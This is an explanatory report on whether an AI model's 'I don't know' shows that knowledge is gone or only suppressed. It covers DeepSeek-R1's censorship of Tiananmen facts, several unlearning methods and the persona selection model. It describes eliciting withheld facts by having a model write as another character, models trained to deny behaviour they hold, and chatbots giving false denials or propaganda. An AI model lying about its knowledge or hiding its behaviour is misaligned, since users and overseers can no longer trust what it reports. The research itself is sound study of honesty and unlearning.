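# When an AI assistant denies knowledge that the same model produces as another character

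## What it can mean when a model says it does not know

A large language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek run on one. Developers sometimes train a model not to talk about a subject because a government censors it, someone has asked for their personal data to be deleted, or the knowledge looks dangerous. The chatbot may then reply that it has no information, which this report calls a denial. The same model will sometimes state the facts correctly when it writes as another speaker, in another language or in answer to a reworded question. This report calls such a correct statement a recovery. A company that promises it has erased someone's data has kept its promise only if the facts are gone from the model, so it matters whether a denial is evidence that they are.

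DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, withholds and supplies facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests in this way. R1 writes out reasoning before it answers. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the model's censorship, includes a transcript in which a user asks for a summary of what happened in the square. The reasoning dates the start of the protests to April, martial law to May, and the crackdown to June 3–4. It ends with a plan to call the topic sensitive, mention the protests, and explain that a detailed summary is not possible.

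In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) gave an updated release of R1 an unfinished document without the usual chat formatting. The model continued it as a second AI system that the document described as unbiased. One continuation began with a question about Tibet and went on to an unrequested exchange about Tiananmen, in which the model wrote both characters. "Chinese AI" declines to answer, and "Unbiased AI" then states that the army cleared the square with lethal force on June 4 and that estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. Over 90 questions on censored topics, the model's ordinary answers scored 15.3 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness, while its continuations as the other speaker scored 82.6.

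### The model and the Assistant

Developers first train a model to predict how a text continues. This phase, called pre-training, uses an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations, and most of what the model can state about the world comes from it. These texts are full of people talking, so predicting them well requires some grasp of how different people talk and what each would know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pre-trained model to an author who has to work out the psychology of the characters in a story. The paper calls these characters personas.

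A chatbot needs the model to produce one particular character, the Assistant. The chat format lays out a conversation as a script, with turns for a User and turns for the Assistant. The person typing writes the User's turns, and the model continues the script by generating the Assistant's. Post-training, the phase after pre-training, adjusts the model's weights so that the Assistant's turns are helpful, accurate and within the developer's rules.

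The difference between the model and the Assistant becomes visible without chat formatting. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unformatted request for a poem about cats. The Assistant would have written the poem, but the model treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file, including version numbers.

When the Assistant denies knowing something in a chat, the model is writing dialogue for a character. The denial is good evidence of what the Assistant will say, but much weaker evidence of what the model could write as another character.

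### Four replies that are easy to confuse

Sometimes "I don't know" is true. If a fictional novelist appears only in a story that was not in the training data, the model has no record of the novelist's birthplace. Having it answer as another character or in another language would produce the right answer only by luck.

A false "I don't know" can use exactly the same words as a true one. Marks and colleagues discuss a chatbot with confidential instructions from the company that runs it. The developer can train the Assistant either to deny knowledge of those instructions or to decline to disclose them when a user asks. Both replies keep the secret, but the denial is untruthful. Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant a character more willing to lie, so they recommend "I can't say" instead.

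In one thought experiment, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who is sincere, whenever the Olympics come up. If the question is whether the model has lost the knowledge, Bob's reply still counts as a false "I don't know", because the model can still write Alice.

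"I can't say" is an open refusal, and it doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that a Qwen model refused 23 of 27 times when asked about 1989. A version of that model edited to remove its refusals called the events by their usual Chinese name, the June Fourth incident, so the original model knew at least something about them.

A false statement gives the reader less warning than any other kind of reply. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often, and clearly, while Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". False statements can also be more common than refusals. Of the ordinary R1 answers that Casademunt and colleagues graded, 16% were refusals and 38% contradicted at least one established fact. However, a false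 statement does not prove that a model is concealing what it knows, since models also make things up when they lack the relevant knowledge.

Many replies fit none of these descriptions well. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reproduces one that is presented as the highlights of Tiananmen Square in 1989 but lists New Year lanterns and dumpling stalls and never mentions the protests. When two models in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* were asked in Chinese whether they support Taiwan independence, they mostly answered that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. Such evasions don't deny any knowledge, so a tester can record only that the fact did not appear.

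### Removal, suppression and persona-bound refusal

Removal means the knowledge is gone, so the model is no better at producing or relearning it than a model that never had it. Suppression means the knowledge remains in the weights, but training blocks its expression in some contexts. Persona-bound refusal is a type of suppression in which the block depends on the Assistant being the speaker.

The words "removal" and "suppression" come from research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. In that research, they usually describe methods. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates methods that aim at the influence of training data on the model's parameters from methods that aim at its outputs, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about legal compliance. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues,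 2025), a survey of the field, likewise sorts methods by what their designers intend, but it also collects evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge often only suppress it. A test therefore has to look at the result, because the designer's intention doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed.

A test needs a standard of comparison to do that. Ren and colleagues use a retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set, the material to be unlearned. Ideal unlearning would make the treated model's outputs match those of the retrained model as closely as possible.

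We can now state the three explanations more precisely. An access route, r, is a combination of speaker, language, wording and answer format. The chance that the model answers correctly through route r is a(r), and the same chance for the retrained model is a₀(r).

- Removal requires a(r) ≤ a₀(r) for every route r.
- Suppression requires a(r) > a₀(r) for at least one route r.
- Persona-bound refusal requires a route r with the Assistant as speaker and a route r′ that differs from it only in the speaker, such that a(r′) > a(r). Because this is a kind of suppression, a(r′) must also exceed a₀(r′).

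These are probabilities because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Casademunt and colleagues sampled ten ordinary answers to each question from Qwen3-32B. A single answer contained on average 45% of the facts on their reference list, and the ten together contained 69%. One denial is therefore a poor estimate of a(r), even for the route that produced it.

The comparison with a₀(r) accounts for lucky guesses. As a hypothetical example, suppose the retrained model guesses a fictional author's birthplace from the author's name, and gets the city right 5% of the time in free answers and 25% of the time when choosing from four options. If an unlearned model scores 0% and 25% as the Assistant, those results are consistent with removal. But if it scores 60% on the open question as another character, with the same language, wording and format, while the retrained model still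 scores 5%, that rules out removal and is enough evidence for persona-bound refusal.

Scores well below chance are also suspicious. A model that picks the right option 2% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, must have some information about which option is right. Its a(r) still satisfies the inequality for removal, so the inequality is necessary but not sufficient for removal.

In practice the retrained model often does not exist. Nobody has published a DeepSeek-R1 trained without any text about 1989, for example, so testers have to estimate a₀(r) by argument. Casademunt and colleagues point out that none of their techniques used data about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the models. This argument is convincing for names, dates and sequences of events, which a model would almost never guess correctly by chance, but it would be much less convincing for yes-or-no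 questions.

By these definitions, R1's knowledge of the protests is suppressed. It is unclear whether the refusal is persona-bound, because the method that elicited the knowledge removed both the chat format and the Assistant. It may not be, since Qwen3 models did not answer more honestly when the same researchers kept the chat format and had the models write the User's turn instead. Marks and colleagues also report that post-trained models resist writing certain extremely harmful material even in plain documents where no Assistant appears, so suppression can evidently extend beyond the character that developers trained.

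The explanations predict different results when a tester changes one thing at a time. "Gain" here means a rise in correct answers that a retrained model would not show.

| Explanation | New speaker only | New language, Assistant still speaking | New wording, Assistant still speaking | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No gain | No gain | No gain | The fact returns no faster than a retrained model learns it |
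| Suppression that does not depend on the speaker | No gain | Gain if the block depends on the language | Gain if the block depends on the wording | The fact usually returns faster |
| Persona-bound refusal | Gain | No gain | No gain | The fact usually returns faster |

These are pure cases, and a real block may depend on both the speaker and the wording. The table still helps in interpreting results that look more informative than they are. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests in which questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same replies as questions in Mandarin. The Qwen model in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* refused all nine times in English and seven of nine times in each of the two Chinese scripts. Missing knowledge could explain these results, but so could persona-bound refusal or a block that responds to the subject in any language. Changing the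 speaker or running a relearning test (brief further training to see how fast the knowledge comes back) is more likely to distinguish these explanations.

### Why one recovery outweighs many failures

If a fact has been removed from a model, no method can recover it. Nobody can try every method, and a failed attempt rules out only the one the tester used. A single sound recovery, however, refutes the claim that the fact was removed.

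Ren and colleagues' survey describes how easily a tester can stop before finding knowledge that a model still has. Some unlearned models answered a full question from the forget set with an invention, as if the knowledge had gone, but gave the correct answer when the prompt contained only part of the question. In another experiment, researchers used a computer search to find text to add to the prompt and recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The survey concludes that no theory currently guarantees that knowledge has been removed from a large language model, and that there is no conclusive empirical way to verify its removal.

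The recovered fact must come from the model and not from the tester or from luck. Ren and colleagues mention an attack that directly alters the numerical form of the input and is powerful enough to make a model output facts it never learned.

Failed attempts to elicit a fact can still be evidence that it was removed, and how strong that evidence is depends on how different the routes are. Suppose a suppressed fact has a 20% chance of coming out on each route, independently of the others. Ten failures in a row then have a probability of about 11% under suppression. Under removal they are close to certain, if lucky guesses are rare, so the odds of removal against suppression rise about ninefold. Now suppose the ten routes are ten languages, the Assistant speaks in all of them, and the alternative to removal is persona-bound refusal. Ten failures are also expected under that explanation, so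 they don't change the odds between the two.

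## How training teaches a model to deny knowledge

Some unlearning methods train the Assistant to say "I don't know". Others try to damage the knowledge itself and leave the model to say whatever it then says. Most of them share one recipe: the developer collects a forget set and a retain set, then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make this total as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

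The forget loss, L_forget, is computed on the forget set and is high while the model still gives the replies the developer wants to remove. The methods differ mainly in how they define this loss. The retain loss, L_retain, rises when the model gets worse on the material it should keep. Ren and colleagues describe two common versions, one measuring how badly the model predicts the retain set and the other how far its predictions differ from the original model's. The weight λ balances the two losses. If it is too low, the model loses general ability, and if it is too high, little changes on the forget set.

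This formula doesn't compare the model with a retrained model. The forget loss measures a stand-in for forgetting, such as the probability of one specific answer, and training can lower the loss without removing the knowledge. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that a low score on the forget set can also come from blanket refusal, random guessing or general damage to the model.

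### Training the Assistant to decline

Ordinary refusal training is part of the post-training of most chatbots. Developers show the model requests paired with replies that decline them, or reward declining over complying, and the model becomes more likely to decline similar requests. This training usually builds on an existing tendency to refuse. *MLLMEraser* (2025) notes that models without safety training already refuse some harmful requests. The trained model typically refuses openly, and nothing in the training pushes it to lose the facts it withholds.

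Fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers works the same way with a different target. For each question in the forget set, the developer draws a denial from a list and trains the model to give it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used a pool of 100 wordings so that the model would not learn only a single phrase. The forget loss is −log π(denial | question), where π is the probability the model assigns to that reply. This expression doesn't include the true answer, so a model that gives the denial 99% of the time has a loss near zero whether or not the facts are still in its weights. The loss also doesn't depend on what the model would write as another speaker. In preliminary experiments for *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that this training tends to link particular trigger phrases to the words "I don't know", and that the link often fails when someone rewords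 the question.

Developers also use "I don't know" training to make models more honest. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) first samples several answers to each question and scores how often the model is right, then trains it to admit ignorance where it has measurably failed. In unlearning, the developer trains the model to say "I don't know" about facts it gets right. Those denials are false when the model learns them, and Marks and colleagues warn against this kind of training.

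The falsehood is easier to see in models that reason before answering. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added a chain of reasoning to every answer in TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on the whole set. They then tried to make it forget 1% of the material, using three kinds of "I don't know" training, and scored forgetting from 0 to 1.

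Training only the final answer produced forgetting scores of 0.92 in the model's answers and 0.08 in its reasoning, so most of the facts still appeared in the reasoning just above the denial. Training the model to reason plausibly towards uncertainty raised the reasoning score to 0.53 but lowered the answer score to 0.68. A third version replaced both the reasoning and the answer with a short denial. After four passes through the training data, the forgetting appeared complete when the model reasoned as usual. But much of the forgotten material came back when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning or cut it to a sentence.

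### Making the answer less likely

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text in the data instead of raising it. It minimizes the forget loss log π(answer | question), which falls by the same amount with each tenfold drop in the answer's probability, without limit. The training therefore keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and it never specifies what the model should say instead.

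*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, argues that training a model against an answer does not invert the original training. One problem is that probabilities must add up to 1, so other replies gain whatever probability the exact answer loses. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that much of it goes to rephrasings of the same answer and called this the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives the exact answer with probability 80%, a paraphrase with 15%, and everything else with 5%. If training pushes the exact answer down to 1% and the other replies keep their relative proportions, the paraphrase rises to 74%, but a test that looks only for the original wording would record a success.

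Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a model's internal representations of three groups of invented authors after unlearning: those it was meant to forget, those it was meant to keep, and those it had never seen. The representations of the kept and never-seen authors stayed close together, while those of the forgotten authors moved far away. If the model had lost the knowledge, it should have represented the forgotten authors like the never-seen ones. It still recognized the forgotten authors, and Ren and colleagues conclude that it used them as a signal to behave as if it lacked the knowledge.

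Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version of gradient ascent. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and let β be a positive number that the developer chooses. The forget loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1, and NPO pushes the answer's probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. The push weakens as r falls. With β = 1, it has 18% of its initial strength when the answer is a tenth as likely as before. This slows the general collapse that gradient ascent can cause, but NPO doesn't specify a replacement reply either, and the squeezing effect persists. When Gu and colleagues asked an NPO-trained model about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew over heart risks, the model produced abnormal strings of repeated tokens.

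### Scrambling the subject or replacing the facts

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal state instead of its answers. As a model reads a text x, each layer computes a long list of numbers, h(x), that later layers use. RMU picks a random direction u and a length c, and for texts in the forget set it minimizes

‖h(x) − c·u‖²

which is the squared distance between the layer's numbers and a meaningless target. The retain loss keeps h(x) close to its original value for other texts. On the forgotten subject, later layers receive something close to noise.

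RMU does not train a model to decline questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that steering towards a random direction barely changes how often a model refuses, while steering towards a direction associated with refusal can make it refuse even harmless requests. An RMU model usually gives an answer. Gu and colleagues' RMU model, for example, answered the Vioxx question with an invented description of the drug.

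Another approach trains the model on falsehoods. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called WHP+, which generates passages about unrelated people, swaps in the name of the person to be forgotten, and trains the model on the result. The model then gave New York City as the birthplace of the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. It also placed Rantzau, a place in Germany that it was supposed to remember, in the state of New York. Such a model seldom denies knowledge and instead gives a confident wrong answer, so the user has no sign that anyone has tampered with what it learned about the subject.

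### Nine methods on the same questions

Gu and colleagues compared nine methods from three families: one that trains refusals, three that scramble or randomize what the model computes (RMU among them), and five based on gradient ascent (NPO among them). They used the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. They also asked about 1,200 of the questions without options and recorded the rejection rate, the share of replies that refused or professed uncertainty. They ran all nine methods on one model, Zephyr-7B, and five of them on another, Llama-3-8B, with these results:

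| Llama-3-8B after | WMDP accuracy | Rejection rate | Rejections repeated when asked again | Chose "I don't know" as fifth option | Chose an irrelevant sentence as fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 71.1% | 5.9% | 94.1% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| "I don't know" training | 70.7% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 27.8% | 0.2% | 12.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
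| NPO | 27.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 28.4% | 0% | – | 57.2% | 57.2% |

Training the model to say "I don't know" made it decline to answer two and a half times as often but barely changed its accuracy. On Zephyr, the method also produced a relatively high rejection rate along with high accuracy. This is direct evidence that training can change what the Assistant says about its knowledge while hardly changing the knowledge itself.

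The methods based on gradient ascent brought accuracy close to chance, but most of them severely damaged Zephyr. After NPO, the model answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591, so its low WMDP score is weak evidence of selective forgetting. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to a forget loss that can grow without limit. That explanation fits gradient ascent, but the NPO loss in their paper shrinks to zero as the answer becomes less likely, so it is less clear why NPO damaged the model.

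RMU did best overall in the assessment. It removed the target knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions, and preserved general ability. But models trained with RMU hardly ever answered that they didn't know. Zephyr's rejection rate was 1.4% after RMU, slightly below the original model's 1.9%.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a model's rejections were stable by asking it if it was really sure it didn't know. They divided the number of questions it rejected in both rounds by the number it rejected in the first. For example, a hypothetical model that rejects 600 of 1,000 questions and maintains 240 of those rejections scores 40%. A second model that rejects only 100 of the questions but maintains 95 of those rejections scores 95%, even though it still answers most of the questions. To account for this, Gu and colleagues also multiplied the score by the first-round rejection rate,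 which would give 24% for the first model and 9.5% for the second.

They applied this to a Zephyr model that had gone through RMU and then "I don't know" training. It rejected 63% of questions at first but only 26% in both rounds. They read this as a brittle façade, but the measure has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't check whether the model then answers correctly, so dropping a rejection doesn't show that the model recovered the knowledge. Second, the "I don't know" training actually used open refusals, such as saying that the model cannot provide information about biological weapons. If a model refuses openly and then says "no" when asked if it is sure it doesn't know, both replies may be truthful. The measure still counts this as backing down, a problem the accuracy figures don't have.

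The last two columns of the table come from a control for multiple-choice denials, which showed that the NPO model was avoiding the first four options regardless of what the fifth said. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the model chose it 71% of the time. It chose the fifth option just as often when they replaced its text with a sentence about liking the weather in California. When they shuffled the positions, the model chose each of these options slightly under 20% of the time, about what guessing among five options would give.

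### Whether a model that has forgotten should say so

Sun and colleagues define unlearning a fact as being as uncertain about the answer as a retrained model. They also assume that a well-trained chatbot will say so when it lacks an answer, so they treat refusal as a mark of true unlearning. If the model gives a wrong answer instead, they call the result obfuscation, because the training has added false connections and left the true one in place.

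The paper's own method, DF-MCQ, generates several hundred multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model to give every option equal probability. The training data contains no refusals, yet Llama-3.1-8B afterwards declined to answer 92.7% of open questions about the people it was meant to forget. With two other unlearning methods, WHP+ and NPO, the refusal rates were 9.2% and zero. On five-option questions, the DF-MCQ model scored 18.9%, about chance, while the WHP+ model scored 36.7%.

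Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. DF-MCQ trains the model to give equal probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions, and Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model said it had no information, so the refusals were not entirely spontaneous. Yes-or-no questions are a more independent test. The WHP+ model said yes to every statement about the person. The DF-MCQ model said yes to 78% of true statements and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. This difference could be a trace of remaining knowledge, but there were only 23 true statements, and the model said yes to another set of false statements about as often as to the true ones.

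Gu and colleagues' results show that refusal is not sufficient evidence of forgetting. This doesn't strictly contradict Sun and colleagues, because they also test the model with forced choices. Refusal is weak evidence when training rewarded it, because the model may have learned to refuse without losing the knowledge. It is stronger evidence when training didn't target it, as was mostly the case with DF-MCQ.

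The two papers do conflict over models that answer wrongly. An RMU model almost never declines to answer, which would count against it under Sun and colleagues' criterion, while Gu and colleagues consider its forgetting effective and fault only its honesty. Gu and colleagues are more convincing in judging forgetting and honesty separately, because many models guess when they don't know. The original Zephyr got 35% of the WMDP biology questions wrong but declined only 1.9% when asked without answer options. A Zephyr retrained without the hazardous material would probably guess too. Sun and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning.

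### Training for both

Several methods from 2026 try to erase the knowledge and teach the model to acknowledge the gap. Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, starts from a model that has already gone through RMU. They record its internal state as it declines 20 unanswerable questions, average the results, and train the model to enter a similar state when it reads about the forgotten subject. The Zephyr model then scored 31% on WMDP and rejected 61% of open questions. It maintained three quarters of those rejections after the follow-up. Without RMU first, the same training left accuracy at 65% and rejections at 2%. ReVa's rejection rate fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds of reworded questions.

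Chen and colleagues call their goal "honest ignorance," meaning that what the model says should match what it still knows. They combine two forget losses in models that handle images and text. One lowers the probability of only the words that carry the answer, such as a person's name. The other trains the model to imitate the replies of a frozen copy of itself that is instructed that the information is unavailable. The researchers block the forgotten words from the copy's output because the copy tends to complete an answer once part of it has appeared.

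When Chen and colleagues forced a model trained this way to choose among four options, it picked the right one 16% of the time. Because that is below the 25% expected by chance, they checked whether an attacker could exploit the pattern. An attacker who discarded the model's first choice and guessed among the other three would succeed 28% of the time, barely better than chance.

They also removed each part of the training in turn. Without the loss that targets the answer, the model still declined well but chose the correct answer 50% of the time, the same masking that Gu and colleagues found. Without the loss that teaches declining, its score for appropriate refusals fell from 4.4 to 1.1 out of 5, and its forced-choice accuracy rose to 58%. The original model had scored 62% on the ordinary multiple-choice test. So the loss that targets the answer did little on its own, and the two parts are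 less separate than the paper's title suggests.

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a quantity called energy, which is high when the model gives low raw scores to all possible next words. They treat high energy as a sign that the model has no confident answer. Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. On WMDP biology, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. On TOFU, the method identified every question about a forgotten author, even when the researchers added instructions meant to cancel the refusal. However, when a reply's energy crosses a threshold, the system replaces the reply with a prepared refusal, so the refusal's wording is not evidence of what the model would have said.

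## How a denial can belong to one character

Training a language model to answer "I don't know" doesn't determine how it comes to give that answer. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, an attempt to predict what such training does. According to this account, post-training refines one of the characters a language model can already write, and that character's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues credit earlier versions of the idea to Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, both in 2022, and to Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that role-play is the best way to understand a chatbot's behavior.

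On this view, a model spreads probability over the characters the Assistant might be, and each training example shifts probability towards those who would have given the reply in it. We can therefore predict the effect of training on a reply by asking what sort of character would give it. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to state that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might. Models trained to put unrequested security holes in code began to express a wish to harm people. This effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because supplying what someone asked for doesn't suggest malice.

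A trait can also attach to a single name. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote German when told to respond as Pangolin. A habit of denying knowledge can probably belong to one character in the same way.

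### Three ways to learn the same denial

In Marks and colleagues' thought experiment, Alice knows about events up to 2025 and Bob only up to 2020. Suppose a user asks who won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Alice would correctly answer Noah Lyles, but the model is trained to deny knowing.

A lying Alice, a switch to Bob, or a filter on everything the model writes would each produce that denial. Marks and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the same text that training a model never to produce sexual content could act like such a filter. In the Olympics case, Alice is about to name Lyles, and the filter replaces the name with a denial. All three explanations fit the training examples equally well, but they predict different behavior outside those examples.

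If Alice is lying, the model should produce the fact when it writes as a different speaker, such as a sports reporter at the stadium, who has no reason to hide it. Rewording the question should make little difference, because Alice understands what the user wants to know and a competent liar would hide it however the question was phrased. Questions that depend on the fact without asking for it are harder for her. Suppose the user says that a friend bet on a Jamaican to win that race, and asks whether the friend won the bet. Lyles is American, so the friend lost. Alice knows this and has to remember to hide it, and she may reveal it if the training covered only direct questions.

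If the switch to Bob only affects who fills the Assistant's turns, the reporter should again supply the name. If the subject triggers the switch everywhere, the reporter may be as ignorant as Bob. Rewording the question is more promising here than against a lying Alice. Marks and colleagues call the switching mechanism a router and suggest that it could be simple pattern-matching that fails on text unlike its training data. An unusual wording might therefore leave Alice in place, and in this case she would answer honestly. Once Bob is speaking, rewording won't help, because he can only guess about the bet.

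Other gaps in Bob's knowledge could distinguish him from a lying Alice. If the same message also asks who won the 2022 men's World Cup, a lying Alice says Argentina, but Bob doesn't know. Bob does know that Paris was due to host the 2024 Games, because the International Olympic Committee chose the city in 2017, so an Alice who denies knowing anything about those Games claims to know less than Bob does.

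A filter on all output should block the reporter as well. Rewording gets past a filter that responds to particular words, but not one that recognizes the subject. The bet is the most informative test, because a filter that blocks only the winner's name doesn't stop the characters from reasoning with it. The model could correctly answer "no", which the filter wouldn't block, and so use a fact that it never states. A tester would need many such questions, since guessing is right half the time.

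If Alice is lying or the model has switched to Bob, the refusal depends on which character is speaking, whereas a filter suppresses the knowledge whoever is speaking. Experiments that change the speaker can therefore detect a filter, but they can't show whether Alice is lying or the model has switched to Bob. The World Cup question is better for telling those two apart.

### Whether Bob really doesn't know

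Marks and colleagues write that under a switch "no persona is ever lying", although the model can still write Alice. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied how far a role changes what a model internally treats as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past. A model playing Darwin in 1882, for example, denies all knowledge of DNA.

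Researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate true statements from false ones, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then tested false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible aether. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model play its role convincingly but moved these statements only 0.05 towards true. When someone challenged the statements, the model defended them just 14% of the time. It often withdrew them while staying in character. As Darwin, for example, it admitted that he was no physicist.

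A heavier method, Open Character Training, moved the same kind of statements by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. After light training, the model seems to be performing ignorance, but heavier training begins to change what the model itself treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a model that contradicts itself across contexts isn't necessarily lying. But their evidence concerns false beliefs more than missing knowledge, and they acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

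Some models do look like the lying Alice. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models trained to hide a behavior, such as dodging requests for meat recipes out of concern for animals. Each model discusses the behavior openly in its reasoning but denies it in its reply when asked directly. The simplest reading is that one character knows about the behavior and lies. The model could still be switching characters between its reasoning and its reply, since Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models treat their reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts.

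Most denials come without such reasoning. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal state distinguishes false denials from honest ones in *The Geometry of Lies*, which cites the Alice and Bob case. They counted a denial as a lie if the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. Bob's denial is a lie by that definition, which depends on the model's knowledge, not the character's.

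One measure came from role-play. Each model played deceptive and honest characters, including some who knew an answer and denied it and some who sincerely didn't know. The measure was the difference between the model's average internal state when playing the deceptive characters and its average when playing the honest ones. Another measure, which didn't involve characters, compared the model's state after questions it could answer with its state after questions nobody could answer, with the same scripted denial following each question.

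They scored each measure by how often it ranked a random lie above a random honest denial, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama replies with identical wording, the broadest role-play measure scored 0.72, but random directions scored as high as 0.73. The knowledge measure scored 0.79. It also beat random directions clearly on a Mistral model and narrowly on a Qwen model, but it failed on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

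The role-play measure mostly detected how a denial was worded. This may be because a model playing a liar is in a different state from a model trained to deny something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model in a fictional scenario may be like an actor, who says false things without meaning to fool anyone. For now, it is easier to tell from a model's internal state whether it has the answer than which character is withholding it, but neither can be inferred dependably.

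### "I don't know" or "I can't say"

Marks and colleagues argue for training a model to answer "I can't say" about confidential instructions because of what the reply implies about its speaker. Someone who has read the instructions but claims not to know them is a liar, and may lie about other subjects too, while someone who declines to share them is only being discreet.

Indirect evidence suggests that dishonesty spreads in this way. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned open models on misaligned samples, as in the insecure-code experiments, and then tested whether they contradicted their own beliefs. According to the summary in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), 1% of such samples in the training data was enough to reduce honest behavior by more than 20%. However, training on misaligned samples is a more extreme intervention than training on polite denials.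 A direct test would train one copy of a model to say "I don't know" and another to say "I can't say", then compare their honesty on other subjects.

The argument that training will make the Assistant more willing to lie also assumes that the model learns to play a liar. To the extent that it instead learns to switch to Bob, who is sincere when he says "I don't know", the training gives no reason to expect more lies elsewhere. The model can switch even when it has confidential instructions, because it can write an assistant that never received any.

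The recommendation still holds because developers can't tell from the training examples which solution the model will learn, so training on false denials always risks creating a liar. Switching to Bob also misleads the user as much as a lie does, and Bob has gaps in his knowledge that nobody intended. Worse, the switch may be harder to detect than a lie, since someone who examined the psychology of every character wouldn't find a dishonest one. "I can't say" avoids these problems because it is true even when the speaker knows the answer.

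The recommendation applies only to knowledge that the model still has. If training has removed the knowledge, "I don't know" is the honest reply, and "I can't say" would wrongly suggest that the assistant is withholding it.

Developers who need a false denial could try asking for it openly in the training prompts, as researchers did with insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. By the same logic, an Assistant that denies knowledge on request would be learning to follow instructions. But the Assistant might then deny the knowledge only when asked to, which would defeat the purpose if developers want the denial for every user.

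### The Assistant as one region among many

A denial can belong to the Assistant only if the model represents the Assistant as one character among others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had the models answer the same 240 questions under each prompt. Another model judged which replies were sufficiently in character. The researchers then averaged the internal states that produced those replies to get a vector, a long list of numbers, for each role.

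They then looked for the main directions in which these vectors differ. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the most important direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as reviewer and consultant. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the ordinary Assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end.

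Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average state minus the average of the role vectors. It points in nearly the same direction as this main line of variation. They also steered models, which means adding the axis to a model's internal state or subtracting it to change the model's behavior. Qwen, playing a debugger, normally gave its name as Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

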